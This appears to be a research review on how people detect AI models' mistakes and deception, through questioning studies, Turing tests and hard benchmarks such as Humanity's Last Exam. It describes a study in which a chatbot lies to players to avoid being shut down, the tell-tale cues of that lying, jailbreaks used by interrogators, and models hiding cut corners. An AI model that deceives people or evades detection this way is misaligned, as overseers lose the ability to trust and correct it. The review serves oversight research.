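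The researchers also tested whether participants' techniques would work when GPT-3.5 used them. They showed the model a conversation from each participant, told it to imitate that person's questioning, and gave it 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75%. No technique raised the score by the ten points needed for a bonus, though one came very close, at 84.9%. The participant who used it had held unusually long conversations, and Recchia and colleagues think that imitating them helped mainly by making the model reason for longer before it answered. This score was also the best of 192 results, so luck would account for part of it.

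To find out why the earlier study had gone so much better, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data. On MMLU, conversations that led to a correct answer had fewer human turns on average than those that led to a wrong one (4.5 against 5.6). In a replication the gap was wider (3.6 against 5.8). The researchers suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without any skill in questioning. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, regardless of which ones the model gets right. Someone who answers those and defers on the rest will score 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%.

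This kind of advantage disappears once models know everything their overseers know. But the reanalysis doesn't prove that the advantage explains the earlier result. People probably ask more about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if asking helped. And on QuALITY, where people working with the model also did better than either alone, the number of turns made no difference.

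In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time, more money and access to the internet. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help. Participants who got it scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction.

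Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, may have been a bigger problem than the quality of the questions. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong and even when they stood to earn $15 for each correct answer. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. The worst of them got half the questions right, while the best two got 88% and 90%, more than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer does harm, but their scores suggest that an organisation could gain a lot by identifying its best investigators.

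### Catching a deceptive model

The model in these experiments made honest mistakes, but *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin et al., 2026) tested whether people could find a model that was allowed to lie. Visitors to an Italian science festival played detective, questioning two chatbots about a fictional crime, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. Both chatbots were GPT-4.1. One was instructed always to tell the truth, while the other had committed the crime in the story and could lie to avoid being shut down. Players could ask each up to four questions before deciding which to shut down.

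In 415 completed sessions, players identified the deceptive chatbot 56.6% of the time, a little better than guessing. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of questions. Players who asked all eight were right 56.4% of the time, and accuracy was highest among those who asked six, but that group had only 36 sessions. Players may have stopped early when they felt sure and continued when they were confused, so these figures don't show what would happen if everyone had to ask more.

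In 65% of sessions, players put many of the same questions to both chatbots, which ought to make any difference easier to see, but this had no clear relation to success. Accuracy was slightly lower in sessions where players asked about details of the case, such as timestamps or access logs (52.8%, against 59.5% in other sessions). Candussio and colleagues suggest this is because both chatbots knew the shared facts equally well. Players who made a direct accusation, such as telling a chatbot that it was lying, were right 50.6% of the time, against 60.2% for the others. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If the gap is real, the accusers may have already made up their minds and stopped testing their guess, and an accusation gives a deceptive chatbot the chance to make a convincing denial.

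The deceptive chatbot could be detected from how it replied rather than from the content of its story. It asked the detective a question back three times as often as the truthful one, and it used a hedging word such as "perhaps" in 30% of its replies, compared with 17% for the truthful one. Its replies were also slightly shorter. A simple statistical classifier that used only such features identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of sessions. Choosing the chatbot that used fewer words was correct in 60.8% of sessions, which was still better than the players did.

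The players' questions were discriminating enough to support a much better verdict than the players reached, since the classifier worked from the replies to those same questions. But the comparison favoured the classifier, because the researchers had fitted it to sessions in which they already knew who was lying, whereas most players had presumably never seen a confirmed example. The instructions in the story also told the deceptive chatbot to "divert" if the detective asked about the crucial moment, and a counter-question is an obvious way to do that. A model that had learned to deceive in some other way might not reply with counter-questions.

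### What interrogators ask in Turing tests

The largest records of people freely choosing their questions come from Turing tests, in which an interrogator tries to tell by text whether a "witness" is a person or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) analysed 4,730 games on a public website and classified the questions in 783 of them. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) randomly assigned 500 paid participants to roles in a controlled version. In both studies, an interrogator questioned one witness for up to five minutes. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the harder arrangement that Turing described, in which the interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time and has to say which is which.

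| Year | Most common approaches | Approaches that went with correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Small talk (27% of games), knowledge and reasoning (23%), awareness of time and surroundings (17%) | Using a language other than English, testing humour, asking about human experiences |
| 2024 | Small talk (36%), social and emotional questions (25%), knowledge and reasoning (13%) | Accusing the witness of being an AI (80% correct), logic and maths (78%), human experiences (75%) |
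| 2025 | Small talk (61%), social and emotional questions (50%), asking whether the witness was human (19%) | Saying something strange, trying a jailbreak |

A jailbreak is a message meant to make a model ignore its instructions, such as one telling it to disregard everything said so far. In all three studies, small talk was the most common approach but was never among the most successful. In 2023, questions about daily activities and the weather were among the least successful. The most successful approaches in 2025 were fairly rare.

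Questions about human experiences were associated with correct verdicts in 2023 and 2024, but by 2025 they were among the least successful. Models may have learned to talk about experiences convincingly enough that these questions no longer exposed them. If so, interrogators were slow to notice, since half of the 2025 games included social or emotional questions. But the studies also differed in their participants, models, instructions to the models and number of witnesses, and any of these differences could explain the change.

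All of these links between questions and verdicts are correlations, as Jones and Bergen stress in the 2024 study. They give the example of an interrogator who has already spotted a machine and is likely to say so, in which case the accusation results from the correct judgement. The witness can also influence both the question and the verdict. Most interrogators who faced ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, identified it easily, and its odd replies probably provoked odd questions and accusations too. Finally, perceptive people may prefer certain questions but would have judged well with other questions too.

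The figures for accusations show why such a correlation is weak evidence that a type of question works. In the 2024 Turing test, accusers were right 80% of the time, well above the average of about 60%. In *RogueAI*, a detective game, accusers did worse than everyone else. Both results make sense if accusations reflect the questioner's confidence and do nothing to expose the witness. That confidence was usually justified in the Turing test but not in *RogueAI*. To find out whether a type of question works, researchers would have to assign it to interrogators at random, an experiment that Jones and Bergen suggest.

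The evidence on whether people can learn to do better is mixed. In 2023, interrogators were more accurate if they had played more games or knew more about language models. The 2024 study found no benefit from such knowledge. In 2025, paid participants recruited online tended to be more accurate if they had more practice, but students did not. Knowledge of language models made no reliable difference in either group.

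### Poor questions or poor reading

A questioner can reach a wrong verdict by asking bad questions that get uninformative answers, or by misreading informative answers. Overseers would need a different remedy for each problem. Most of these experiments record only the verdict, but some of the results strongly suggest misreading.

In the 2025 Turing test, Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to behave like a shy young person who was into internet culture. Interrogators who compared it with a real person chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If its answers had been indistinguishable from a person's, they would have chosen it about half the time. Their questions must therefore have revealed a real difference, which the interrogators noticed but misinterpreted. The reasons they gave most often concerned linguistic style, such as a typo or a casual phrase, which Jones and Bergen had told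 the model to imitate.

Finnish judges made a similar mistake with a newer model. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 judges question GPT-5.2 and another person in Finnish, with no time limit. The researchers expected the model to fail because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided. In the 58 rounds where judges relied mainly on language, they made about 20 more wrong identifications than right ones, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. In the 24 rounds where they relied on their knowledge of language models' abilities and habits, they made about seven more right identifications than wrong ones, though this fell just short of statistical significance.

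Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested how well people read answers without having them ask the questions. They collected answers by people and by GPT models to the same short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, then showed 3,824 people pairs of answers and asked either which came from a person or which came from an AI. To measure how much the answers revealed about their source, they trained a statistical model to identify it from features such as length, typos and punctuation. The model was right 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5.

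So GPT-5's answers were only slightly harder to tell from a person's, but people found the task much harder. Zhao and colleagues measured their performance with a sensitivity score on which zero means guessing. For people who had to pick out the AI's answer, it fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5. For people who had to pick out the human's, it fell from 1.10 to 0.27. With GPT-4 they could rely on length, because its answers were noticeably longer than people's. GPT-5's answers differed mainly in punctuation and the absence of typos, and people made much less use of these clues. (GPT-5 itself used them well when it took the judge's place.)

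People misread some replies because their questions were weak. The best questions produce replies that need little interpretation. If a model says to walk to the car wash, the mistake is clear whatever the style of the reply. The same may be true of jailbreaks in a Turing test, because a witness that abandons its persona on command has shown that it is a machine. Small talk, by contrast, brings replies that either a person or a good imitator could have given, so the interrogator has to judge by style. But the sharper questions depend on knowing a specific weakness beforehand, and the festival players didn't know of any in GPT-4.1.

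### How far the results apply to overseers

Nearly all the questioners in these experiments were amateurs: students, festival visitors and people recruited online. Professional overseers have more practice and learn over months which of their suspicions were right. Individuals differed widely in the small group that Recchia and colleagues studied, so average results may be a poor predictor of what a carefully chosen team could do. But people who described themselves as knowledgeable about language models had at best a small advantage in the Turing tests, so familiarity with AI is probably not enough without training in the task itself.

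The sessions were also short, at five minutes for most of the Turing tests and no more than eight questions in *RogueAI*. More time alone may not help much, as the Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes and their results were no better than chance. But even in the longest session, people had far fewer resources than overseers, who can ask the same question a hundred times, change one word and ask again, or compare the model with an earlier version. Recchia's participants could reset the conversation and repeat a question, but only by hand and within a few minutes.

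The models were mostly old, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Participants who caught GPT-3.5's mistakes usually did so by making it contradict itself, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently. Newer models probably contradict themselves less. They also make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so an overseer who trusts them will be right more often but will get less practice at noticing when they are wrong.

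Participants had a large advantage over real overseers because they knew what they were looking for. Players of *RogueAI* knew that exactly one of the two chatbots could lie, and interrogators in the 2025 Turing test knew that exactly one witness was a machine. Even in Battleship, where people choose every question themselves, they know in advance that there are four ships. An overseer has no such guarantee, and usually has no truthful version of the model to compare it with. The experiments therefore test how well people write questions and interpret the answers, but the experimenters mostly decided which weakness to look for.

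Researchers could separate questioning from reading more directly by having one group question the models and several other people, some of them trained, judge the transcripts. If the trained readers did well with everyone's transcripts, the original questioners had misread good answers, but if they did well only with certain people's transcripts, those people had asked better questions. The *RogueAI* classifier is a rough version of the trained reader, and the 415 transcripts it used, each with the guilty chatbot marked, would be enough to start with.

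## What the makers of hard exams report

People who write hard exams for AI models usually have expertise that most participants in those experiments lacked, and sometimes they can win prize money. They also try each question on a model while writing it, so they find out immediately whether the model can answer it.

### Writing questions against a live model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020) set the pattern in *Adversarial NLI*. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether it makes a given statement true, makes it false or leaves it open. A paid writer received a passage and one of these three labels, then wrote a statement that fit the label but the model might mislabel. The writer saw the model's answer immediately and tried again if it was right. When the model was wrong, other people checked the writer's label. After each round, the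 researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new statements, and started again.

| Round | Attempts the model got wrong | Confirmed by checkers | Tries per confirmed success | Time per confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 5.9 minutes |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 4.7 minutes |

The yield more than halved after one round of retraining, and each success took nearly twice as long. The overall yield didn't fall again in the third round, probably because the researchers added passages from news, fiction and other new sources. On Wikipedia passages, which they had used before, it dropped to 6.9%. The checkers also rejected more of the apparent successes as the models improved, from 38% in the first round to about half in the other two.

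Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2021) saw a similar decline in *Learning from the Worst*, where trained writers tried to fool a hate speech detector. The detector got more than half of their entries wrong in the first round and a little over a quarter in the fourth. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a website where people could write questions to try to fool live models on several tasks. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) had writers try to fool a model over 20 rounds, using a small set of passages. A model trained on the writers' examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than a model trained on ordinary examples, so the writers had found weaknesses that mattered beyond their own questions.

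Trivia writers still use the method. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes tournaments for mixed teams of people and AI systems, with questions aimed at known AI weaknesses such as wordplay and cultural references. One AI player heard the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the right answer was Christ. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones might do much better.

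In *Adversarial NLI*, anyone who read the passage carefully could check the writer's label. Exam makers later turned to specialists for questions that strong models would fail, but few other people can check a specialist's answer.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known expert exam comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in 2026, the Center for AI Safety and its co-authors describe how they made it. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions with short, settled answers. A program put each question to several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question that needed an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Reviewers with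 graduate degrees then helped the writers improve their questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed on about 13,000 questions, or nearly one attempt in five. After review, 6,000 of these became candidates, and 2,500 are in the public exam, or only one for every 28 attempts. The last rate is slightly low because some candidates went into a private set. Some attempts were also revisions of earlier questions, because the organisers encouraged contributors to rework a question if a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

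The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The total of $500,000 averages $200 per public question, which is very little for specialist work. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which was probably the main reward for most contributors.

When the exam came out in early 2025, o1 scored 8.0%, the best result among models that could read its images. The score was low partly because o1 was one of the models that had to get a question wrong for it to be included. It could score above zero mainly because models sometimes get a question right on one try and wrong on another. A new model no better than o1 would probably have scored somewhat higher, because nobody had removed the questions the new model happened to get right.

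Later models did far better. GPT-5 scored 25.3%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent company, at 55.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The rise from 8% took about 22 months. According to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*, the exam's developers predicted at the launch that models would pass 50% by late 2025.

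### FrontierMath and the Berkeley weekend

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had commissioned Epoch to collect 300 problems with unpublished solutions. By April 2025, o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, could solve about 20% of them, so Epoch was already collecting a fourth tier of problems meant to challenge even professional mathematicians. Epoch offered $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini couldn't solve. Contributors agreed to discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, in case an AI system scanned their email and learned from it.

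Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes how Epoch finished the set. In May 2025, Epoch brought 30 leading mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend to write problems that they could solve but o4-mini could not, and after two days they had ten. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia, posed a problem that experts would have recognised as an open question in number theory, suitable for a PhD. The model read the related literature, worked on a simpler version and then produced a correct solution, all in about ten minutes.

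Sixty days of work for ten problems is six days each, not counting preparation. At eight hours a day, that is nearly 500 times as long as a paid writer needed for a confirmed success in the second round of *Adversarial NLI*, and far fewer people could have done the work. But this comparison exaggerates how much harder it has become to make a model fail, because the mathematicians were looking for problems at the edge of their field. Several newer models failed the car wash question, which needed no expertise, though it has become much harder to find a failure that shows the limit of a model's ability in a subject where it is strong.

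Such failures also don't last. When Epoch launched the fourth tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after launching it.

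These numbers fit Esposito and Zhang's argument that each replacement for a worn-out test costs more than the last. The reward per problem was about 37 times the average prize money per public question in Humanity's Last Exam. But the two projects covered different subjects and paid people differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. AI systems that rewrite old questions might lower the cost.

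### How the filter collects wrong answers

Selecting the questions that models fail also selects wrong answer keys, and a simple formula shows how many. Suppose a share e of the keys are wrong, and a model correctly answers a share s of the sound questions (the ones with right keys). The model will seem to fail nearly every question with a wrong key, since it would have to make the same mistake as the author to get credit. The share of its apparent failures that come from wrong keys is then

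e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

With 1,000 questions and 5% of the keys wrong, the result depends heavily on how good the model is:

| Sound questions the model gets right | Real failures | Failures caused by wrong keys | Share caused by wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

A key that was accurate enough for a weak model can therefore be nearly useless for finding the faults of a strong one.

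The same thing happens when people select questions for a new exam. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts to write a question for Humanity's Last Exam had wrong answer keys, nearly all of those 3,500 would have stumped the models, making up about 27% of the 13,000 that did. Reviewers could have caught them, but Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, say that reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if it would take more than five minutes.

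Several groups have since audited the exam. Its developers had students from leading American universities work through two samples of 200 questions, and used the first round to find and fix common problems. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, compared chemistry and biology answers with the published literature (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The developers then organised their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire exam with outside experts, AI models and their own reviewers.

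| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exam's developers, second sample | 200 from all subjects | Experts disputed an estimated 15.4% |
| The Decoder, on FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| The exam's developers, follow-up | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disputed about 18% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16 wrong or physically impossible |
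| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound as released, 1,143 repaired, 689 uncertain |

The audits differ partly because they count different things. In the developers' follow-up, the figure rises from 18% to 25% if a single expert's dissent is enough to flag a question. The developers argue that one reviewer can easily be mistaken, since in several cases another reviewer knew of an old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer. Some answers come from the question writers' own experiments and may not appear in the literature. This is a fair defence, but it means outsiders sometimes can't tell a wrong answer from a right one that only the question's writer can confirm.

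Some questions have no single right answer. One physics question in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* is about metal fatigue, and the solver has to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses one million gets no credit. Three other questions described imaginary universes too loosely to determine the answer.

Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with unclear notation or missing information as well as questions with wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong. If the two scores cover the same questions, and the whole gain came from the ones that had been wrong, they make up about a quarter of the exam.

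Errors on this scale would change what a high score means. If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong and a model never matches a wrong key, its best possible score is 84.6%. A model that scores 74.2% has then answered about 88% of the sound questions correctly, and wrong keys cause about 60% of its apparent failures. If a quarter of the keys are wrong, they cause nearly all of those failures. These figures are probably too high, because the model might have seen the published keys in training or found them with its tools, and so matched some wrong ones. Even so, anyone studying such a model's failures to learn about its weaknesses would spend much of the time on errors in the exam.

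The developers have since made a smaller version called HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in the company's October 2026 tests, which leaves 320 apparent failures. If only 2% of the answer keys were still wrong, those errors would explain at most 20 of the failures. An overseer could therefore learn far more from a refined set of this kind than from the original, even though the refined set has fewer questions.

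Strong models can help refine the exam. Zhai and colleagues had several models try each question up to eight times and compared their answers with the key. They also found that a model's confidence was strongly related to whether a question contained an error. However, models were often confident and wrong on this exam, and several models may make the same mistake. If auditors changed the key whenever strong models confidently disagreed with it, they would lose the questions that expose a weakness the models share. Zhai and colleagues left the final decision to human experts, which is safer but slow.

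### Problems with unpublished solutions

The First Proof project avoids some of these problems by using research that its contributors have finished but not yet published. On 5 February 2026 a group of 11 mathematicians released ten lemmas, which are minor theorems used to prove a larger result, and gave AI systems about a week to prove them. Mathematicians produce lemmas in their ordinary work, so they don't have to invent anything for the test. Each contributor has already worked through a proof, so the problem is unlikely to rest on a mistake.

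Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* describes the first round. In the organisers' own trials, models confidently presented a proof of every lemma, but only two proofs were correct, and a nearly identical proof already existed for one of those two lemmas. An archived sketch of a proof for another lemma was also online, but the models still failed to complete it. OpenAI spent the week working on the problems with its newest internal models and feedback from human mathematicians. Its chief scientist thought six of its ten solutions were probably right, but other mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of them.

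Most of the other submissions were convincing nonsense, and experts needed days to go through them. The main work in a short-answer exam is writing the questions, and a program can mark the answers in seconds. When the answers are proofs, much of the work is in marking them, and better models can make marking harder by producing wrong proofs that look right.

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers paid experts to spend two days grading together at Harvard. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). It was still faster than peer review, which takes half a year or more for a typical proof. The graders accepted proofs with small, easily fixed flaws, as journals do, but some proofs were so borderline that the final scores are ranges. The best system proved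 six or seven of the ten new lemmas, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro proved four or five.

The best system, built at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, had the same ChatGPT model at its core. When that model got stuck, it could call other models, including Claude and Gemini. An overseer who had tested only ChatGPT-5.5 Pro would have underestimated what people could do with it. When a model fails a hard question, it has failed in one setup, and someone else may find a better one.

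The project also had trouble recruiting companies. The organisers wanted to test publicly available models under strict rules, and only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed. Each round needs ten new results that their authors are willing to hold back, so First Proof can hardly grow to the size of Humanity's Last Exam.

### Problems that nobody has solved

The mathematicians at Berkeley were already talking about a "tier five" of problems that none of them could solve. Unsolved problems are attractive as tests because there are plenty of them, no solution can have leaked into a model's training data, and there is no answer key to get wrong. A correct solution is also valuable in itself, whereas the answer to an exam question is of little use after the exam.

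Most of the effort goes into checking answers, and the amount varies enormously. A counterexample may take a few minutes to verify, but a long proof can occupy specialists for months. Formal proofs reduce this work because a program such as Lean can check every step, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with a Lean version, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Lean works well for mathematics, but no equivalent program can check a proposed cancer treatment or economic policy.

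Unsolved problems are also poor at exposing weaknesses. If a model fails to answer a question that no one has answered in 50 years, the overseer learns almost nothing, since an excellent model would probably have failed too. Success would be informative, but it would reveal a strength. First Proof's lemmas are better in this respect, because someone has already shown that each can be solved with a reasonable amount of work.

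AI is also quickly using up the best-known open problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025. At the same pace, the other 68 would be resolved in about 13 months, though they may well be harder. Mathematicians will keep posing new problems, but they will find it increasingly hard to know in advance whether the models can't solve a problem or nobody has tried it on them.

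### Hard questions and bad behaviour

Exam makers have had to solve only part of an overseer's problem. They need questions with settled answers that can be marked automatically, so Humanity's Last Exam banned open-ended questions and subjective interpretations. It also banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction, to avoid spreading dangerous information. These rules exclude most of the situations in which a capable model might behave badly, such as a request it ought to refuse or a long task in which it could cut corners and hide it.

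Exam makers also have an easier time deciding what to look for than overseers do, because specialists can ask about their own subject. One question in the exam is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Anyone who knows the anatomy can see that this is a promising place to look for a gap in a model's knowledge. Nobody has comparable expertise in the ways a particular model might deceive its users.

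A mathematician who can no longer write a problem that GPT-6 Astra fails has lost one way of finding its limits. They might still be able to catch it lying about whether it ran a calculation, because that takes access to the computer's logs but no advanced mathematics. So the fact that hard exams soon become easy for models isn't direct evidence that people are losing the ability to find misbehaviour. It matters indirectly, because the better a model is at a task, the harder it is for an overseer to tell whether it did the task honestly.

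Hard exams bear most directly on safety when the ability they test is itself dangerous, such as designing a pathogen. Overseers then want to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a test that every new model passes can't show how far beyond it the latest one is. A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying and its testers gave it a good setup. A high score can overstate what a model can do. Kevin Zhou, a physicist at Berkeley quoted in The Decoder, points out that passing an exam is very different from doing research, which is much less structured. Kelly and colleagues also found elementary mistakes even in models near the top of the hardest tests.

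## Easy questions that strong models still get wrong

In 2025, leading mathematicians needed about six days of work for each problem that o4-mini failed, yet far newer models still get much easier questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind released a collection of such questions, *Humanity's First Exam*, in November 2026. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong. The people who wrote the exam work in AI, but the questions need no expertise, and the project began with model mistakes that ordinary users had posted on X and Reddit.

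### How Google DeepMind made the exam

Kelly and colleagues combined those posts with published lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams to make a pilot set of 500 questions. Many of these tested several skills at once, so a wrong answer didn't show which skill was missing. The researchers therefore divided the material into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or telling what an arrow points to.

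They then wrote new questions, each aimed at one skill. A question had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. They asked five models, from the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to GPT-5.5, each question four times and kept it if any model got it wrong even once. By the end of June 2026 they had 321 questions.

Next they wrote four variants of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or details of the picture. Each variant also had to make some model fail at least once, and they achieved this for all but six of the 321 questions. After trials with people and an audit, they removed more than half of the families, each made up of a question and its variants. They then dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four, or 544 questions.

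The filter was fairly loose. Five models each tried a question four times, and one wrong answer was enough to include it, so a question that every model answered correctly 96.5% of the time still had an even chance of getting in. But the filter did select for failure, so the scores don't measure how often models get everyday questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues also don't report how many questions they discarded because every model passed, so we can't calculate what share of the writers' questions exposed a failure. However, the writers weren't targeting most of the models tested later, since 16 of the 18 came out after data collection had ended.

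"Easy" also needs some qualification, because individual people using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad got 90.8% of the opening questions in the final exam right, typically taking about a minute. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher than that on single tries at the whole exam. The comparison favours the people, since the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of their four raters solved.

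### Right once, right on average and right every time

If a model has a 98% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, it is practically certain to be right at least once in four tries. The chance that it is right all four times is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. If it answers four such questions four times each, the chance that every answer is right is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%.

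Kelly and colleagues use this last measure, the chance of a perfect record over a whole family, as their main score, and they estimate it from six tries at each question. For example, if a model gets a question right on five of its six tries and four of those six are drawn at random, the chance that all four are right is one in three.

| Model | Single try | At least once in four tries | All four tries | Whole family, four tries each |
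|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 91.5% | 81.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 89.4% | 79.2% | 51.7% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries, but on average had a perfect record on 85.8% of families. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, mostly fails the same questions repeatedly rather than making mistakes at random. If its mistakes were independent, it would have a perfect record on only about 70% of families, but it had one on 92.4%. A model that always failed 2% of the questions and always passed the rest would also score about 92%, provided the failures were in different families.

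An overseer learns little by asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same easy question again, but may learn something by changing the picture or the wording. Repeating a question is more useful with weaker models. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on every try, and the rest from questions it missed only sometimes.

### Where easy questions still work

Most of the remaining failures involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception. The most common of these errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Over half of the counting errors were near misses, such as answers that were off by one. A second AI judge chose the same cause 84% of the time.

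GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall is equivalent to about ten of the 136 families, and all but one or two of those include images. On text, people's easy questions have nearly stopped working against it, at least when it has time to think. The picture changes when users or developers turn the model's reasoning effort down, as they might to save money. These are the whole-family scores for two models at high and low effort:

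| Type of question | GPT-6.2 Astra, high | GPT-6.2 Astra, low | Gemini 4 Carbon, high | Gemini 4 Carbon, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and symbols | 98.3% | 57.2% | 97.5% | 55.1% |
| Reasoning and language | 88.9% | 88.9% | 83.7% | 63.1% |
| Space and position | 90.1% | 72.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% |
| Vision | 90.2% | 83.7% | 69.9% | 66.8% |

Simple questions about sorting a list or editing a string of letters can therefore still expose weaknesses in the version of a leading model that some users get. An overseer who tested only the strongest setting would miss them. Extra thinking helps much less with vision, presumably because a model that has misread a picture can't correct the mistake by reasoning from that misreading.

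Even good writers seem unable to predict which version of a question models will fail. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which drew wrong answers in 78 of 108 tries. The other three questions drew only 11 wrong answers combined. The original question was the most-failed member of its family only about a quarter of the time, as would be expected by chance. Writing several near-copies of a promising question is therefore an easy way to find failures. But a failure often reveals little beyond that one question, since among the top 12 models, most families that produced any failures did so through a single question.

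When 15 models fail the same question, the answer key is suspect. Kelly and colleagues had checked that family by hand and found the answer unambiguous. Across the whole exam, an AI judge rated only 3% of the wrong answers, roughly 170, as possibly defensible. One or two wrong keys would produce about that many, since 18 models each tried every question six times. Such errors hardly affect most scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra misses only about a dozen questions, so one or two wrong keys would account for a noticeable share of its apparent weaknesses.

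### What happened to the car wash question

Some models still got the car wash question wrong after it became widely known. It soon spread from Mastodon to the technology forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. Newer models didn't always do better. When Wunderlich repeated the question, GPT-5 correctly recommended driving in seven runs out of ten, while the later GPT-5.2 never did.

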